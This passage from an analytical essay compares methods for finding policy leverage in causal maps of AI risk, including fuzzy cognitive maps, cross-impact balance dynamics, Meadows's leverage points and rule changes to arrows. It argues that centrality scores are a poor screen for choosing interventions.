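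A fuzzy cognitive map can show how a policy affects a loop, such as one where accidents raise public concern, concern brings regulation, and regulation reduces accidents. Suppose rapid AI development also causes accidents and stays on throughout. Every arrow has a strength of 1, and a node switches on if its weighted input is above zero.

| Step | Accidents | Concern | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
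| 0 | on | off | off |
| 1 | on | on | off |
| 2 | on | on | on |
| 3 | off | on | on |
| 4 | off | off | on |
| 5 | off | off | off |
| 6 | on | off | off |

Regulation starts late, works, and then lapses because people have stopped worrying. The cycle repeats indefinitely, with accidents half the time. A policy that keeps regulation on stops accidents from the next step. Keeping concern on also stops them, but one step later if regulation is off at the start. Regulation has the lowest betweenness of the three (1, compared with 3 for accidents and 2 for concern), although it is the most effective place to act.

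The extra inputs are the weights, a starting state and a rule for switching nodes on. The choice of rule can matter a lot, as it did for the Humber economy, and so can the starting state. When Adigun and colleagues gave equal weight to seven altered stroke maps, the combined map could settle into either of two fixed states or either of two repeating cycles. They call the set of starting states that lead to one such pattern its basin. Even a temporary policy could have a lasting effect if it moved the system into a better basin, and no score for a single node would show this.

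A simulated cycle isn't necessarily a forecast. The original stroke map settles into a cycle in which blood pressure alternates with diabetes, but patients don't gain and lose diabetes at regular intervals. The simulation's steps also have no fixed length. The safest use of such a map is to look for possible reactions to a policy and then ask experts whether they are plausible.

*The Agentic Leash* (2026) uses a language model to extract such a map from a *Wall Street Journal* article about AI by Henry Kissinger and colleagues. The map includes a loop in which human-AI interaction and human cognition affect each other. Running the map shows what follows from the article's claims, but not whether they are true.

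### How long effects take

Cross-impact balance analysis deals with feedback by looking for stable combinations of factor states. Experts list factors, such as the strictness of policy, and a few possible states for each. They score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, typically from −3 to +3. A stable combination, called a consistent scenario, is one in which every factor is in the state that the others support most.

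The standard method finds these scenarios but doesn't show how to get from one to another. In July 2026, Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026), in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*, proposed an extension that estimates how a scenario responds to a push. Leaving out random noise, their equation is

dx_j/dt = Σ_i x_i · w_ij + u_j − x_j

where x_j is how far factor j has moved from its state in the scenario, w_ij is the influence of i on j, and u_j is the outside push. The last term pulls the factor back. After a long time, the response to a steady push is the total effect, including all feedback. Before then, the equation also gives the order in which effects arrive.

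Applying it to the three options in the nine-node example shows why time matters. The table gives the reduction in risk from the same budgets as before, assuming all nodes respond equally fast. One unit of time is how long a node takes to make about 63% of its adjustment while its causes stay constant.

| Time since the policy began | Testing | Emergency response | Government coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
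| 1 unit | 0.006 | 0.008 | less than 0.001 |
| 2 units | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| 5 units | 0.070 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Long run | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.048 |

Emergency response is the best choice at first because it is one arrow from the catastrophe. Coordination becomes the better choice only after more than five units of time. If the danger could arrive within a year or two, the decision maker needs to know whether a unit is a month or a year. The expert scores don't include that information. Ross and colleagues suggest asking experts how long the fastest factor would take to respond, then using the answer to convert the units to calendar time.

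Their example is a map of the energy transition with 15 factors and five consistent scenarios. At the net-zero scenario, a sustained push on "energy security pressure" eventually reverses through feedback, ending at −0.39 for each unit of push. Someone monitoring the transition could mistake this reversal for a failed policy. Moving from net zero to an intermediate scenario takes an estimated effort of 4.22, while returning takes 4.82, so the method can show that some changes are harder to undo than to make.

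Ross and colleagues' ranking of levers is less convincing. They acknowledge that when influence isn't mutual, their formula gives the transpose of the response in their own equation. Transposing swaps causes and effects, so if we take the equation literally, the total they use for a factor's influence on the others measures the influence it receives from them. Energy security pressure, which ranks first in one of the fossil-fuel scenarios, may be the factor that reacts most instead of the best lever. The same swap would make the catastrophe the strongest lever in the nine-node example, with a total of 1.39. It doesn't affect the reversal of −0.39, because a factor's effect on itself stays in the same place in the matrix.

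The analyst also has to scale down all the scores so that feedback doesn't grow without limit. In the energy example, this meant multiplying them by a factor between 0.053 and 0.087. Like the discount in Katz centrality, this factor affects how much indirect influence counts, although Ross and colleagues report that their broad findings held over a wide range of values. They also added random errors to the scores 10,000 times, which barely changed the average estimate of effort. But those errors were independent, so the test doesn't cover a bias that all the experts share.

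The equation is most accurate for small moves away from a scenario. When the researchers split the largest transitions into two stages and recalculated the influences halfway, the estimated effort rose by 4% to 21%. A catastrophe would probably be a large move, so I would trust such a model more for the early effects of a policy than for the catastrophe.

### Changing the arrows

Some of the most powerful interventions may not act on a node. A 1999 version of Meadows's list has twelve places to intervene, numbered from 12 (least effective) to 1 (most effective). The table groups them by what they would change in a causal map.

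| Place on the list | What changes in the map |
|---|---|
| 12: numbers, such as budgets and standards | Usually the level of a node |
| 11 to 9: buffers, physical structure and delays | How quickly nodes respond, and some of the arrows |
| 8 and 7: the strength of balancing and reinforcing loops | The weights on the arrows in a loop |
| 6: flows of information | Which actors can react to what |
| 5 and 4: the rules, and the power to change the system's structure | Which arrows exist and how strong they are |
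| 3 to 1: goals, mindsets, and the power to go beyond any mindset | What people are trying to achieve, and so potentially the whole map |

Centrality scores the nodes of a fixed map, so at best it helps to choose among the interventions in the first row. Meadows estimates that these receive about 95% of our attention, even though "there's not a lot of power in them". Replacing the people in charge also belongs in the first row if their successors work under the same rules and goals.

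A mapmaker could add a node called "rules" and give it arrows to everything it affects. Its score would then depend on how many arrows the mapmaker drew, and it would be the same for a minor amendment as for a complete change of the law. To compare those, the analyst has to change the arrows and recalculate. In a linear acyclic map, changing the weight from i to j by Δw_ij changes the outcome by

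x_i × Δw_ij × (total effect of j on the outcome)

where x_i is the current level of the cause. Suppose a rule halves the influence of competitive pressure on testing, from −0.6 to −0.3. If competitive pressure is one unit above its baseline, testing rises by 0.3 units and the risk falls by 0.06. If competitive pressure is two units above, the risk falls by 0.12. If it is at its baseline, the rule has no effect yet, but it would protect against a future race by lowering the total effect of competitive pressure from 0.16 to 0.10. The extra inputs are the current level of the cause and the new strength of the arrow.

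Changing an arrow can be especially valuable when it is part of a loop. If two developers each match 90% of the other's spending increases, an initial increase by one of them grows to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 times its original size. A policy that lowered the matching rate to 80% would almost halve this multiple, to about 2.8. But lowering the rate from 30% to 20% would only reduce the multiple from 1.10 to 1.04.

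Meadows's ranking comes from experience with systems and is not a general law. Meadows accepts that numbers can matter, especially in the short term. The list is most useful for checking whether all the options being considered are adjustments to nodes.

Companies may also react to a policy in ways that change the map. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that AI regulation often displaces harm because developers adapt, for example by redesigning systems to stay out of a regulated category. Paz recommends mapping the actors and their incentives to find leverage points, then simulating policies before adopting them. The paper doesn't test this approach, but it identifies another input that a fixed map lacks, which is how each actor would respond to a policy.

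### Is centrality good enough as a first screen?

A defender of centrality could reply that these methods require numbers nobody has. This is partly true, particularly for AI. Engineers can estimate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its parts, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that modern AI systems can't easily be divided into parts this way. On this view, analysts should use centrality to shorten the list of nodes, then make the difficult estimates only for those that remain.

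But several of the methods need less than this argument suggests:

| Method | Minimum input beyond the arrows |
|---|---|
| Minimal cut sets | Which causes are enough alone and which must occur together |
| Sets of interventions | A goal, and a way to score each set |
| Leverage | Rough effects, costs and achievable shifts |
| Fuzzy cognitive maps | Signs, a starting state and a switching rule |
| Cross-impact balance | A score for every pair of states |
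| Changes to arrows | The cause's current level and the arrow's old and new strengths |

Rough inputs have drawbacks too. Fifteen factors with three states each require up to 1,890 cross-impact scores, which is a lot for a panel to provide. The broad probability bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend can separate only large differences. The three reductions in the cost example (0.08, 0.048 and 0.03) are all between 0.01 and 0.1, so bands covering a factor of ten would leave them tied. A tie would justify collecting better estimates or considering all three options, but not using betweenness to choose among them.

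Unweighted centrality also relies on assumptions about the missing numbers, because it treats all arrows as equally strong and all nodes as equally easy to change. Assigning the strengths at random, as in *Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)*, at least shows how much the results depend on them.

Screening is harmless if it only decides the order in which the analyst studies all the nodes. The analyst can also safely drop a node with no directed path to the catastrophe, provided the experts haven't left out an arrow. Checking for a path doesn't require centrality. It removes dead ends from a large map but keeps all eight candidate nodes in the nine-node example.

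Dropping nodes because they score low is risky. If an analyst keeps only the five nodes with the highest betweenness (competitive pressure, testing, security, undetected flaws and hostile hands), emergency response is dropped. This does no harm if the budget can raise emergency response by only 0.1 units, because testing is then a better use of the money. But if the budget could raise it by 0.5 units, it would reduce the risk by 0.15, almost twice as much as testing. The analyst would then have discarded the best option without finding out, because nobody estimates the achievable shift for a dropped node.

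Using several measures wouldn't help, because degree, path counts, outward closeness, betweenness and Katz centrality all rank emergency response last or tied for last. Other last lines of defence, such as an emergency shutdown system or a stockpile of vaccines, could easily have the same position, with one arrow to the catastrophe and none coming in. Checking a few discarded nodes at random wouldn't help much either, since an analyst who checks five of 50 has only a 10% chance of finding the best one.

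A better way to shorten the list is to start with the nodes that the decision maker can change directly. In the nine-node example, these might be government coordination, testing, security, open publication and emergency response. The analyst can then ask experts how far the budget could move each node, roughly how much that would change the risk, and in which direction. Five nodes require 15 answers, and emergency response stays on the list long enough for someone to estimate its effect.
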